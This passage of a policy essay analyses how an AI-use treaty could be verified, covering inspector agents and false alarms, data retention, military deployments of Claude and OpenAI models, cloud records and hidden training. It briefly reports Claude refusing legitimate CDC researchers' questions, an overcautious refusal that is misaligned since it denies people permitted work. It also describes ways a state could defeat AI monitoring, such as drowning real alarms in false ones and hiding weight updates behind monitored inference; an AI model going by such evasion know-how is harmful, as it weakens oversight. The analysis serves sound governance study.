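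Readers who commented on Cankaya's draft online said these numbers could help A cheat without having to evade the inspector. A could let its violations set off alarms and rely on thousands of false alarms to teach B to dismiss them. One commenter argued that diplomacy alone couldn't solve this, because the inspector's false positive rate limits what any later investigation can establish, whoever runs it.

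B could not rely on a rise in alarms to reveal the campaign. If the inspector's errors are independent, the daily count of false alarms varies by about 55 either way, the square root of 3,000, so a hundred genuine alarms would not stand out. A hundred in 3 million corresponds to about 570,000 prohibited requests a day across Cankaya's fleet, more than five times as many as in the earlier example of an influence campaign. Week-to-week changes in real traffic would hide even more.

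Investigating alarms at random works better. Suppose again that only three of the 3,003 alarms are genuine. If B investigates 51 of them, it has about a 5 per cent chance of including at least one genuine alarm that day, which is roughly the level that deterred A when the loss from exposure was twenty times the gain from cheating. If 100 of 3,100 alarms are genuine, 51 investigations have an 81 per cent chance of including at least one. A large number of false alarms therefore does not by itself defeat deterrence, provided that B can tell a violation from a mistake when it investigates.

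### From an alarm to a finding

As with failed matches, Cankaya proposes tests in advance and then agreed steps that each disclose more than the last. Cankaya regards the content of an investigation as partly political and doesn't specify the steps. One commenter called this the least developed part of the proposal. The criticism has some merit, since the whole system depends on this part once an alarm sounds.

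Methods already described suggest what such a series might look like:

1. Inside the sealed environment, a second inspector rereads the flagged record along with others from the same account. Nothing leaves the building.
2. Both countries learn which hash the inspectors flagged and which rule the record may have broken. A can answer with further evidence, such as a contract for a security test.
3. A committee like the one that Scher and Thiergart propose reads some of the remaining conversations and reports only its findings.
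4. A identifies the office responsible and lets international inspectors interview its staff.

If the second inspector keeps the three genuine alarms and repeats one in ten of the false ones, about 300 false alarms remain. A committee that reads five randomly chosen conversations a day then has about a 5 per cent daily chance of seeing a genuine violation. Without the second inspector, it would have to read 51 a day for the same chance. If a campaign keeps producing three genuine alarms a day, the committee's chance of seeing a violation rises to about 78 per cent over a month. The committee would read about 1,800 conversations a year, nearly all of them innocent. A might accept that number if it could choose some of the committee's members and keep them from taking anything out of the room.

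The agreement would also have to deal with refusals. If A could refuse a later step without facing the penalty for a missing record, it could stop every investigation before the decisive evidence was revealed. But if B could demand that step at any time, it could use false alarms as an excuse to learn about A's government. A fixed quota of random readings would limit both kinds of abuse.

More reading would not settle what the request about the retired teacher was for, so investigators would have to find out who sent it and where the text went. A could claim that its press office was practising writing for older readers, and B would need a witness or a copy of the published post to show otherwise.

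## What would users, companies and states have to disclose?

A committee that investigated alarms in country A would read many innocent conversations. The people who wrote them would have no say in it, and some conversations would contain things that neither they nor their government could safely show anyone. Even if software did almost all the reading, someone would have to store the conversations until the software read them.

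### Whose secrets are in the record

OpenAI lists uploaded files, images, audio and data from connected services among the personal data it collects, so an inspector who opens a single chatbot conversation may find a medical report or a colleague's emails. Disclosure could also endanger legal privilege, which normally lets a client keep conversations with a lawyer out of court. The client can lose that protection if the lawyer shares those conversations with outsiders. In its guide to AI tools, the Illinois ARDC, which regulates the state's lawyers, describes the ideal setting as zero data retention, meaning the provider keeps no requests or answers after serving them. Some business tools don't offer it, and the guide says these may be inappropriate for sensitive personal information, especially without the client's informed consent.

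Companies hold their customers' data as well as their own trade secrets. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes how eight members of a financial-security group, which includes security chiefs from Goldman Sachs and Citi, spent months working out with Anthropic what a large bank would need before it could use the most capable models. They wanted to settle who holds the data, who holds the encryption keys, what automated review can see and when a human may look, all of which a treaty would also have to settle. These questions matter more for agents, because an agent working through a bank's internal documents and software handles far more confidential material than a chatbot answering a customer's question.

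States risk exposing military and intelligence work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a "transparency-security tradeoff", in which a government may see verification as a threat to its security or as interference in its domestic affairs. The board considers the tradeoff most acute where basic information, such as a data centre's location or capacity, could reveal something strategically important. Conversations with a model can reveal much more, since a single prompt from a country's general staff asking it to compare two landing sites could expose an operation.

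Confidential filing may be enough for basic information. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests that developers could submit lists of their hardware privately to a central authority, as states do with their nuclear declarations, but rates this as hardly feasible for now because no such authority exists. The UN board also mentions neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together, but one party's intelligence service would be reluctant to send its conversations to a building that the other helps to guard.

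### Thirty days or none

Auditing past use requires stored conversations, but many customers want their provider to delete them. Anthropic and OpenAI agree that deletion is a problem because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) gives OpenAI's example of a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. A provider can't compare conversations if it deletes each one immediately.

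From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required 30 days' data retention for its most capable models, even for business customers who previously had zero retention. In an August risk report, it said it expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, especially if competitors did not do the same. On 19 August, OpenAI said it would keep offering zero retention and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026).

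Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Anthropic's data retention requirement led companies including Microsoft to restrict their internal use of its models. In September Anthropic announced an alternative. More than 100 customers helped develop it, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

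| Arrangement | Who stores the conversations | What the provider's staff can see |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's standard terms for its most capable models | Anthropic or the cloud company that hosts the model, for at least 30 days | Conversations that approved reviewers open, for example after an automatic flag |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer, in its own cloud account | Depends on whom the customer chooses to review flagged activity |
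| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form while the customer holds the keys | The category and severity of an alert |

Anthropic still has a retention requirement, despite the title of Willing's article. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, whose latest listed models are from November 2026, gives 30 days as the default. Eligible customers can have zero retention for their internal applications, but only until they can move to the new system. Anthropic can withdraw this option, and its live classifiers still check all traffic.

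Zero retention in these newer systems means the provider keeps no readable copy. OpenAI makes an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse, which it must report by law. The customer controls the record of other conversations. This should work well when a criminal steals a bank's password, because the bank wants to find the criminal and its staff can read everything. TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* reports that customers want their own people to do such reviews.

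OpenAI would learn the type and severity of an alert and could close the account, but the customer would decide whether to share the conversation, even when the customer is the suspect. An outside verifier would also need the customer to hand over hashes in advance, as in Cankaya's design.

These terms also leave out most individual users. Axios notes that OpenAI's zero-retention controls do not cover its free or paid consumer plans. Individuals usually have to accept the standard terms, while a bank can negotiate over who reads its conversations.

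### How long does a verifier need the records?

Random sampling does not require A to store records for long. If B picks from each day's records within a week, A can delete the rest, and B's chance of catching a continuing campaign still grows. In the earlier example, that chance passed 95 per cent in the seventh week, though A never needed to store more than about a week of conversations at a time.

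Investigating a particular suspicion requires older records. Under a 30-day limit, an investigator who first becomes suspicious at the end of June will find little or nothing from before June. Cankaya's proposal to re-examine old records with better software would require keeping them for years, which would make any theft of the archive far worse. At 17 billion requests a day, A's archive would hold about 500 billion requests after 30 days and 62 trillion after ten years.

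A compromise would be to delete most records quickly and keep only the ones B has sampled. At 11,000 records a day, ten years of samples would come to about 40 million. B could reread these with better software, but couldn't retrieve a conversation it hadn't sampled.

Data-protection law favours short storage but sets no single limit. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than their purpose needs. It does not protect trade secrets as such, so Willing's claim that storing proprietary data breaches it is too sweeping. A provider might justify 30 days as the time it needs to detect attacks. Keeping everyone's conversations for ten years in case an inspector wants them would be much harder to justify, unless a new law required it. The parties to a treaty could pass such a law, so privacy rules would not necessarily prevent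 long storage.

### The New York Times and the chat logs

In a copyright case, a court has already had to consider the conflict between deleting chat data and preserving it as evidence. The New York Times sued OpenAI in late 2023, alleging that the company had trained its models on the newspaper's articles. In May 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to keep its chat logs indefinitely so that the newspaper could look for infringement (Engadget, *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*). Willison (2025), in a piece with the same title, notes that the order covered even private chats. OpenAI argued that this threatened its users' privacy, but in June District Judge Sidney Stein told it to keep preserving the logs, according to Law360.

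OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, TechRound reports, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang formally terminated it on 9 October. Logs already saved under the order remained accessible, and OpenAI still had to keep data from certain accounts.

By then the two sides were also arguing over which conversations OpenAI had to hand over. On 7 November Wang ordered it to produce 20 million logs with identifying details removed. She refused in December to reconsider, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025), and Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. In March Wang told OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs that predated its filter against reproducing protected text. She put off deciding whether to penalise the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*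 (2026). The general duty to preserve logs is over, but the court can still order OpenAI to disclose conversations it has kept.

OpenAI had offered to search the 20 million logs itself and produce only the conversations involving the plaintiffs. Wang rejected this, and Stein agreed with her. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* lists the privacy protections the judges relied on: the limited sample, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order restricting what recipients may do with the material.

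OpenAI's search would have exposed far fewer conversations, but the plaintiffs would have had to trust their opponent to choose the evidence. B would likewise have to trust A if A ran the filter on its own records. Privacy is also limited because someone who describes her illness, job and town may be recognisable even after OpenAI has removed her name.

### From weapons to dissent

Critics of such systems worry more about what a government could do with the equipment later than about the first list of prohibited uses. An inspector agent looks for whatever its instructions describe, so an official can rewrite them to find requests for help with organising a strike instead of requests for help with a nerve agent. The expensive parts, such as the taps on every line and the complete records, stay the same. A rule against covert influence would need even less rewriting, because dissidents who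 write under false names for fear of arrest may produce the same posts as A's invented citizens.

A verifier's need for complete coverage makes this worse. Someone who distrusts one provider can switch to another or run a model at home, but neither option avoids a system that covers every copy. B might not object if A misused the system to read the conversations of A's opposition, since B wants to protect its own citizens from A's campaigns. A could even tell its citizens that the treaty obliges it to keep the records.

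Lists of prohibited uses also grow. The 2026 amendments to the EU's AI Act add two prohibitions that few people would oppose. A government could win support for a longer list one reasonable addition at a time. Conversations can also be put to a new use without any change to a list. In the New York Times copyright case, the court ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers 20 million logs, although people who had asked ChatGPT for advice had no part in the dispute.

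The parties could limit this risk by keeping the list of prohibited uses narrow and hard to change. If every addition needs both countries' consent, A can't add strikes on its own. This protects people better under some prohibitions than others. Few people have an innocent reason to ask for a working nerve agent recipe, but covert influence is close to ordinary political speech. A treaty that put protecting dissidents first might leave out influence campaigns, and B then couldn't use it to check its original suspicion.

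Inspectors could also release verdicts instead of transcripts. That would protect A's secrets from B, and A's citizens from B's officials. It would do much less to protect A's citizens from A itself, which runs the servers and can copy the conversations before any inspection. A verdict can also cause harm, because police who want to arrest strike organisers may need only their names.

### Can verification leave conversations alone?

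AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Factories that make AI chips, companies that buy them and data centres that house them would all register with the government and accept inspections. Some critics called this a "global panopticon". The blogger Scott Alexander rejects this surveillance objection to Plan A.

*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Astral Codex Ten) compares Plan A with American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register and submit to inspections. Alexander says these rules annoy doctors and patients and sometimes contribute to shortages, but haven't created a police state. He concedes that Plan A's ban on training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is a real loss of freedom. But he argues that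 the ban involves no surveillance, because nobody would search private computers for existing models.

Alexander is right that registering a chip factory reveals nothing to the government about anyone's conversations. For the same reason, B can't learn from it what A's ministries use a model for. His comparison is also less reassuring when applied to use. He mentions that pharmacies have to enter each sale of a controlled medicine in a database that every doctor in the state can consult, and the equivalent for AI would be a register of what people ask.

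He also points out that companies already read some conversations, and cites the debate inside OpenAI about the Tumbler Ridge account. More monitoring could still do harm, because states can imprison users, which is a more serious penalty than a company closing an account.

Alexander adds that Plan A calls for zero data retention in consumer AI, and suggests that this is the only way to end such monitoring. Zero retention would prevent later audits, because B could not sample deleted conversations. But a provider could still filter each conversation and alert the police before deleting it, so the plan would also need a rule about what providers may filter for and whom they may alert. Losing the record matters less under a plan that mainly controls chips and training than under a treaty that prohibits particular uses.

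### What chemical weapons inspectors may see

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also bases its ban on purpose and protects secrets. *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, from the OPCW, which carries out the inspections, explains that toxic chemicals count as weapons unless they are for permitted purposes and their types and quantities fit those purposes. A waterworks can hold chlorine to disinfect water, but the same chlorine would be a chemical weapon if its owner meant to gas people with it. A stock far larger than the waterworks could use would be evidence against its owner.

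Inspectors can therefore examine more than intent. Britain declares each year which of its plant sites work with certain chemicals, and international inspectors visit some of them to check the declarations, according to the country's energy department, DESNZ.

If one state suspects another, it can request a challenge inspection, even of an undeclared site. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives the rules. No inspector may come from either state, and the inspected state must provide access within 108 hours of the team's arrival at the point of entry. The two sides then negotiate what the inspectors may see, an arrangement known as managed access. The inspected state can:

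- remove sensitive papers and cover equipment
- log off its computers
- limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals, or what they break down into, are present
- let inspectors choose some buildings at random instead of entering all of them

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state can also restrict access to protect national security, but not to hide a violation. If it covers an object, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the object is unrelated to the suspected violation. Inspectors should begin with the least intrusive methods they find acceptable, and they may not keep material that proves irrelevant. The Convention's separate annex on confidentiality is as legally binding as its articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*.

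Several of these rules would suit an AI treaty. Choosing buildings at random is like sampling records, and testing only for listed chemicals is like reporting whether a conversation violated the treaty without revealing its text. The committee that reads A's conversations could exclude citizens of both countries and destroy its notes on conversations that show no violation.

### Why a conversation is harder to inspect than a chemical plant

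A chemical plant can log off its computers during an inspection because inspectors can find evidence in its tanks and pipes, but in a data centre most of the evidence is on the computers. A plant can also cover a machine and still show that it isn't making weapons, perhaps by lifting part of the cover. But a person or a program has to read a conversation to tell whether it is relevant to the treaty.

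Chemicals leave traces, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors take wipes and soil samples around a site. A conversation with an AI model could easily be deleted in the 108 hours that can pass between inspectors' arrival in a country and their access to the site, and it may leave no trace unless someone holds its hash.

Quantity is also weaker evidence of purpose for AI than for chemical weapons. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, contrasts sarin, a nerve agent with no civilian use, with AI chips, which can train both medical models and cyberweapons. The contrast is at least as sharp for text. A large stock of sarin is very hard to explain innocently, but ten million short posts could come from an advertising agency, and a single conversation about a pathogen could be a serious violation.

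Andersson Sundén and colleagues also expect inspectors to be hard to hire. International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn at least $500,000. The inspectors' procedures would need constant revision too, because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, whereas the Convention's procedures from 1997 still largely work.

States have also been unwilling to request challenge inspections of countries that a great power protects. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore propose that unusual computing activity automatically trigger an inspection. That could work for undeclared chips, but if every flagged conversation triggered an inspection, the 3,000 false alarms a day in the earlier example would lead to 3,000 inspections a day.

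Managed access also relies on the inspected party to protect its own secrets. A plant manager who knows inspectors are coming can cover a machine. But people don't know which of their conversations in A's records B has picked, and A decides what to shield. A would have good reason to shield a general's conversation but very little to shield a dissident's.

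## What happens when the customer is a government or runs the model itself?

A government that buys a model from a private company can also limit what that company sees, mostly by choosing where the model runs. A developer can read requests and close accounts on its own service, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002. If the model runs anywhere else, some of the evidence stays with the customer or an intermediary.

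| Where the model runs | What the developer can usually see | Who has the rest of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | Requests, answers, accounts and timing, for as long as it keeps them | Victims and online platforms, which see the effects |
| The customer's account with a cloud company | Whatever the contract sends back, such as alerts from a misuse filter | The customer has the conversations, and the cloud company has the bills |
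| A classified government network | Almost nothing, unless its own staff work there | The government and its contractors |
| The customer's machines, under a licence | The contract, the payments and any requests for support | The customer |
| Any machine, after the developer publishes the weights | Download counts and whatever users make public | Whoever runs the copy, and any cloud company that rents them chips |

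A contract can help the developer learn more about how the model is used. For example, the developer could ask for reports from a filter on the customer's machines, or for permission to place staff with security clearances inside a ministry. A government may not agree to such terms.

### What Anthropic could see of military use

The most detailed public account of a classified deployment is in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security work, on platforms run by Anthropic's partners.

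Anthropic's safeguards on the commercial version of Claude can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a weaker monitor that gives each prompt a risk score but can't block anything. Anthropic can't see the prompts or the scores, and it can't change a model or shut it down once the Pentagon has it.

That left the usage policy, which the court described as "a purely contractual limit". The Pentagon's version permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Suppose an analyst asks Claude to match a list of phone numbers with home addresses. This may be ordinary foreign intelligence if the people live abroad, but if the analyst does it for a million Americans, it is probably the mass surveillance that the policy prohibited. Anthropic could not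 see the list or the number of requests.

An auditor with a security clearance could use the stored risk scores to decide which prompts to read, without showing Anthropic any of them. The scores would probably need a different design for this purpose, because a request to match phone numbers looks much less dangerous than a question about explosives.

### "All lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. According to the California court, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare.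 He also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had other suppliers who had never raised them and would never have a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or the government might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

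Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation, giving the Pentagon up to six months to change suppliers. Hegseth also said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The formal letter reached the company on 4 March, the same day that Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract to say "we are very close here". In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that the letter applied only where customers used Claude directly in Pentagon contracts.

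Neither side's wording would have given Anthropic any evidence of what the Pentagon did. Under "all lawful uses", a secret programme would break the contract only if it were illegal, and someone would first have to decide whether it was, using facts that the government controls. A ban on named uses would be easier to apply, but only once the facts were known.

The two bans could still have mattered. Officials who intended to follow the rules would have known what was banned, and a whistleblower could have pointed to a specific breach. Anthropic would also have had clearer grounds for ending the contract.

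### A question about a raid

In early January 2026, American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. After press reports that the military had used Claude in the raid, an official told Axios that Anthropic had asked whether this was true, which suggested to the Pentagon that the company might disapprove. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon or, outside routine technical conversations, with partners such as Palantir, the software company through which the military used Claude. Both accounts appear in Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026).

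A senior official later said, in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), that an Anthropic executive had contacted a Palantir executive to ask about the raid. Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* reports that the conversation took place during a regular check-in between the two companies, and that the Palantir executive took it as a sign of disapproval. On a podcast quoted by Fortune (2026), Michael said he had worried that a guardrail or a refusal might stop the software during the next operation and put troops at risk.

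It is still unclear what the Anthropic executive meant. The California court found nothing in the government's record to show whether the concern was about Claude's ability to do the work, the operation's legality or its morality. The two sides agreed that before the Pentagon acted against the company, Amodei had told it that Anthropic did not object to the use.

If the officials' account is right, Anthropic tried to learn about a military use of its model by asking a contractor. A contractor may not know the answer or may not be allowed to give it, and this one also had a military customer to keep happy. Anthropic seems to have lost a good deal of trust by asking, so other developers may decide not to ask.

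According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders also said in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call to ask for permission when it needed an exception to one of the two bans. Michael saw this as a request for a role in approving operations. Anthropic would have learned from these calls only about the uses the Pentagon chose to mention, which are probably not the ones a verifier worries about most.

### Two courts and one model

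Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two different statutes. On 27 August 2026 the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had hidden access to deployed models, but its lawyers still argued that the company could secretly build its own moral and policy views into a model before delivering it.

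The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled the other way on 25 September under the second statute. It accepted that Anthropic could be a supply-chain risk without any hostile intent. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports the majority's view that Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model afterwards. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the vote was two to one and that the court also pointed to Anthropic's theoretical ability to supply updates. The California court had found that an update replaces the whole model, and that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test the new one first.

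Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two pieces of evidence that the D.C. Circuit relied on: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a potential operation would violate its terms. The refusal was apparently a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude. The California court found that Anthropic had worked promptly to resolve it. If the potential operation was the Venezuela raid, Anthropic's assertion is hard to reconcile with Amodei's assurance that the company didn't object.

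On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably grant the rehearing, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The California court's injunction against the other designation remains in force, but the Pentagon can still exclude Anthropic under the statute that the D.C. Circuit considered.

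The D.C. Circuit's ruling matters for verification because training is the one restraint that still works when a developer can't see how its model is being used. A model trained to refuse to help with mass surveillance will apply that rule wherever it runs. But it has to judge the purpose from the request alone, and the refusals at the health agency show that it can misjudge legitimate work. The developer also doesn't learn about the refusals, so they can prevent some violations without giving anyone evidence of the rest. A military customer may also see any possible refusal as a danger, and after this ruling, developers who want Pentagon contracts have more reason to remove refusals from their models.

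### What OpenAI claims it can check

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon for classified networks on 27 February, the day Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic. The company says that three kinds of use are off limits: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit. In OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company claims that it can check these limits itself, by the following means:

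- The models run only in the cloud, and not on "edge" devices, meaning computers in the field or inside a weapon.
- OpenAI runs its own safety software, including classifiers that it can update.
- OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside the government, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop".

If all of this works as described, OpenAI sees far more than Anthropic did. But the contract clauses it has published contain only limits on use. Classifiers, records and OpenAI's staff appear only in the company's description of the agreement, which leaves open whether a classifier's flag reaches anyone at OpenAI, whether cleared staff may read the flagged conversation, and whom they may tell. People with clearances generally can't publish what they see on a classified network, so the public would have to take the company's word for the result.

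The published clauses also leave the Pentagon some room. It may use the system for "all lawful purposes", and the ban on the system independently directing autonomous weapons applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI says later changes to law or policy won't matter, because the contract refers to the standards as they exist today. The published text partly supports this. It cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by date, 25 January 2023, but gives no date for "applicable law" or "Department policy".

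OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons need a model on an edge device. This is reasonable for a drone that has to keep working after it loses its radio link, but less convincing for a weapon that receives its target before launch, since a model in the cloud could choose the target.

On 2 March OpenAI published stronger wording that bars anyone from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sources. This addresses part of Amodei's concern about gaps in the law, because a government can learn a great deal about people from data that anyone can buy. But the new clauses prohibit only intentional or deliberate surveillance. A classifier can't determine an analyst's intent from a request to match phone numbers with addresses, and it may not be able to determine whether the people are Americans.

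The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. OpenAI could probably check this more easily than any other term in the deal, since it depends on who has an account and not on what they use the answers for.

Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater" in an internal memo, which the technology news site The Information published and the California court later described. He runs Anthropic, a competitor that had just lost its government business, so the remark is weak evidence by itself. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. It would first have to be confident in evidence it might be unable to share, and it would know from Anthropic's treatment how the government might respond.

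### The storage records that Microsoft checked

A company that rents out computers can sometimes confirm a prohibited use without reading the customer's files. In 2025, the Associated Press and others reported on how Israel's defence ministry used Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, during the war in Gaza. Microsoft (2025) said in May that it had interviewed employees, examined documents and found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It added that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

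On 6 August, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call made a more specific allegation, as EFF, an American digital-rights group, recounts. They reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, used Azure to store and process intercepted communications, including phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit this use. On 15 August the company announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with help from technical consultants.

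On 25 September Microsoft's president told employees that the company had disabled a set of services for a unit of the ministry. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) wrote that the reviewers had relied on Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements and internal messages, and had not opened the ministry's content. The records supported parts of the Guardian's report, with evidence that the ministry used AI services and Azure storage in the Netherlands. Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain because of its privacy commitments to customers.

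An Associated Press report in The New Arab went further, stating that the review had found Microsoft's products were helping to carry out mass surveillance. Smith's narrower claim fits the evidence better. Business records can show how much storage a customer uses and where, but not whether the files are intercepted calls or hospital scans. The journalists' sources said what the storage was for, and Microsoft's records made their account credible enough to act on. The reviewers in May could presumably draw on similar records, but they had no claim about a particular unit and kind of file to check them against.

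Storage records helped in this case partly because recorded speech takes up a lot of space. At 13 kilobits a second, a standard rate for mobile calls, a million five-minute calls fill

1,000,000 × 300 × 13,000 / 8 ≈ 490 gigabytes

while a million posts of 250 characters fill about a quarter of a gigabyte, some 2,000 times less. If country A ran its influence campaign on a rented cloud, the storage bill would not reveal it.

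Microsoft's decision also affected only its own services. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to passages reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to the newspaper's request for comment. A customer that loses one host can take the same work to another, where the investigation would have to start again unless cloud companies share what they find.

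### Weights that anyone can download

A developer that publishes a model's weights doesn't know who is using the model. It receives none of the users' requests, and they can train the model further to remove its refusals. The developer can't recall a copy or switch it off.

A licence can still forbid certain uses, but the developer has to rely on outside evidence to discover a breach. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted Meta's Llama model for military purposes, although Meta's terms prohibited military use. The evidence was a paper the researchers had published. Users who want to hide a breach have no reason to publish such a paper, and a developer that discovers one may have to enforce its licence in a country whose government approves of the use.

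Running a large open model takes little equipment. A single server with eight chips, like the one in the test mentioned earlier, could generate millions of short posts a day.

### What a cloud company can still notice

Many people who download a model don't own such a server and have to rent one from a cloud company. Without reading the customer's conversations, the company knows who pays, which chips they use and for how long, and where they connect from. It also receives complaints from outsiders, for instance when someone uses one of its addresses to host a fake bank website or attempt a break-in.

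Customer-identity rules would make these records more useful. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report those who trained large models that could help with malicious cyber activity. A foreign customer who rented chips only to run a downloaded model would have had to show who they were, but running the model would not have triggered a report.

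An identity check can stop a customer whose name is on a sanctions list and makes it harder for a banned customer to return under a new account. It can also connect several small accounts to one payer. It works less well against front companies, resellers and stolen accounts.

The size of the order is also a poor warning sign. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, the eight-chip server costs

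8 × 24 × $3 = $576 a day

which is unlikely to stand out among the bills of ordinary businesses. A threshold low enough to catch it would catch a great many start-ups and university laboratories too.

These records are most useful to country B after other evidence has raised a suspicion. If A's ministry runs an open model on its own server, there is no outside host to keep records, so B has only the posts and whatever its intelligence services or a whistleblower can add. But if A's agency rents chips abroad to hide its involvement, it leaves records in a country that A doesn't control. B could trace some of the fake accounts to the addresses they connect from and ask that country's authorities who paid for the servers. A front company's name on the invoice wouldn't prove that A was responsible, but it would give investigators someone to question.

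## Can running an approved model amount to prohibited AI research?

A treaty meant only to slow AI development may still have to prohibit using existing models for AI research. If countries A and B agree not to build stronger models for some years, and B checks only that A isn't training any, A's approved models can still help to build a successor just by answering requests. Their answers can become training data for a stronger model, or they can do the research itself by suggesting methods, writing code and interpreting experiments.

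### Training that is mostly inference

In the first stage of training, called pre-training, a model learns to predict text, and the chips exchange updates to the weights almost constantly. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts at a task:

1. The model makes many attempts, for example at repairing a faulty program.
2. Software scores the attempts, perhaps by testing whether the repaired program works.
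3. The training software adjusts the weights so that successful attempts become more likely.
4. The adjusted model makes the next set of attempts.

The first step is inference, and it uses a large share of the computing power. A could therefore do it openly, in data centres that B monitors, and hide only the adjustment of the weights.

Clymer's *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* analyses a case in which 95 per cent of a developer's computing power is under verification and 5 per cent is in secret data centres. The 5 per cent is a rough guess. Intelligence agencies' past estimates of hidden assets such as tanks and warheads had a median error of about 15 per cent, and Clymer expects chips to be easier to count. There are too few secret chips to train a model on every attempt it makes, but Clymer cites research suggesting that a model trained on only the most informative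 5 per cent of attempts improves at a similar rate.

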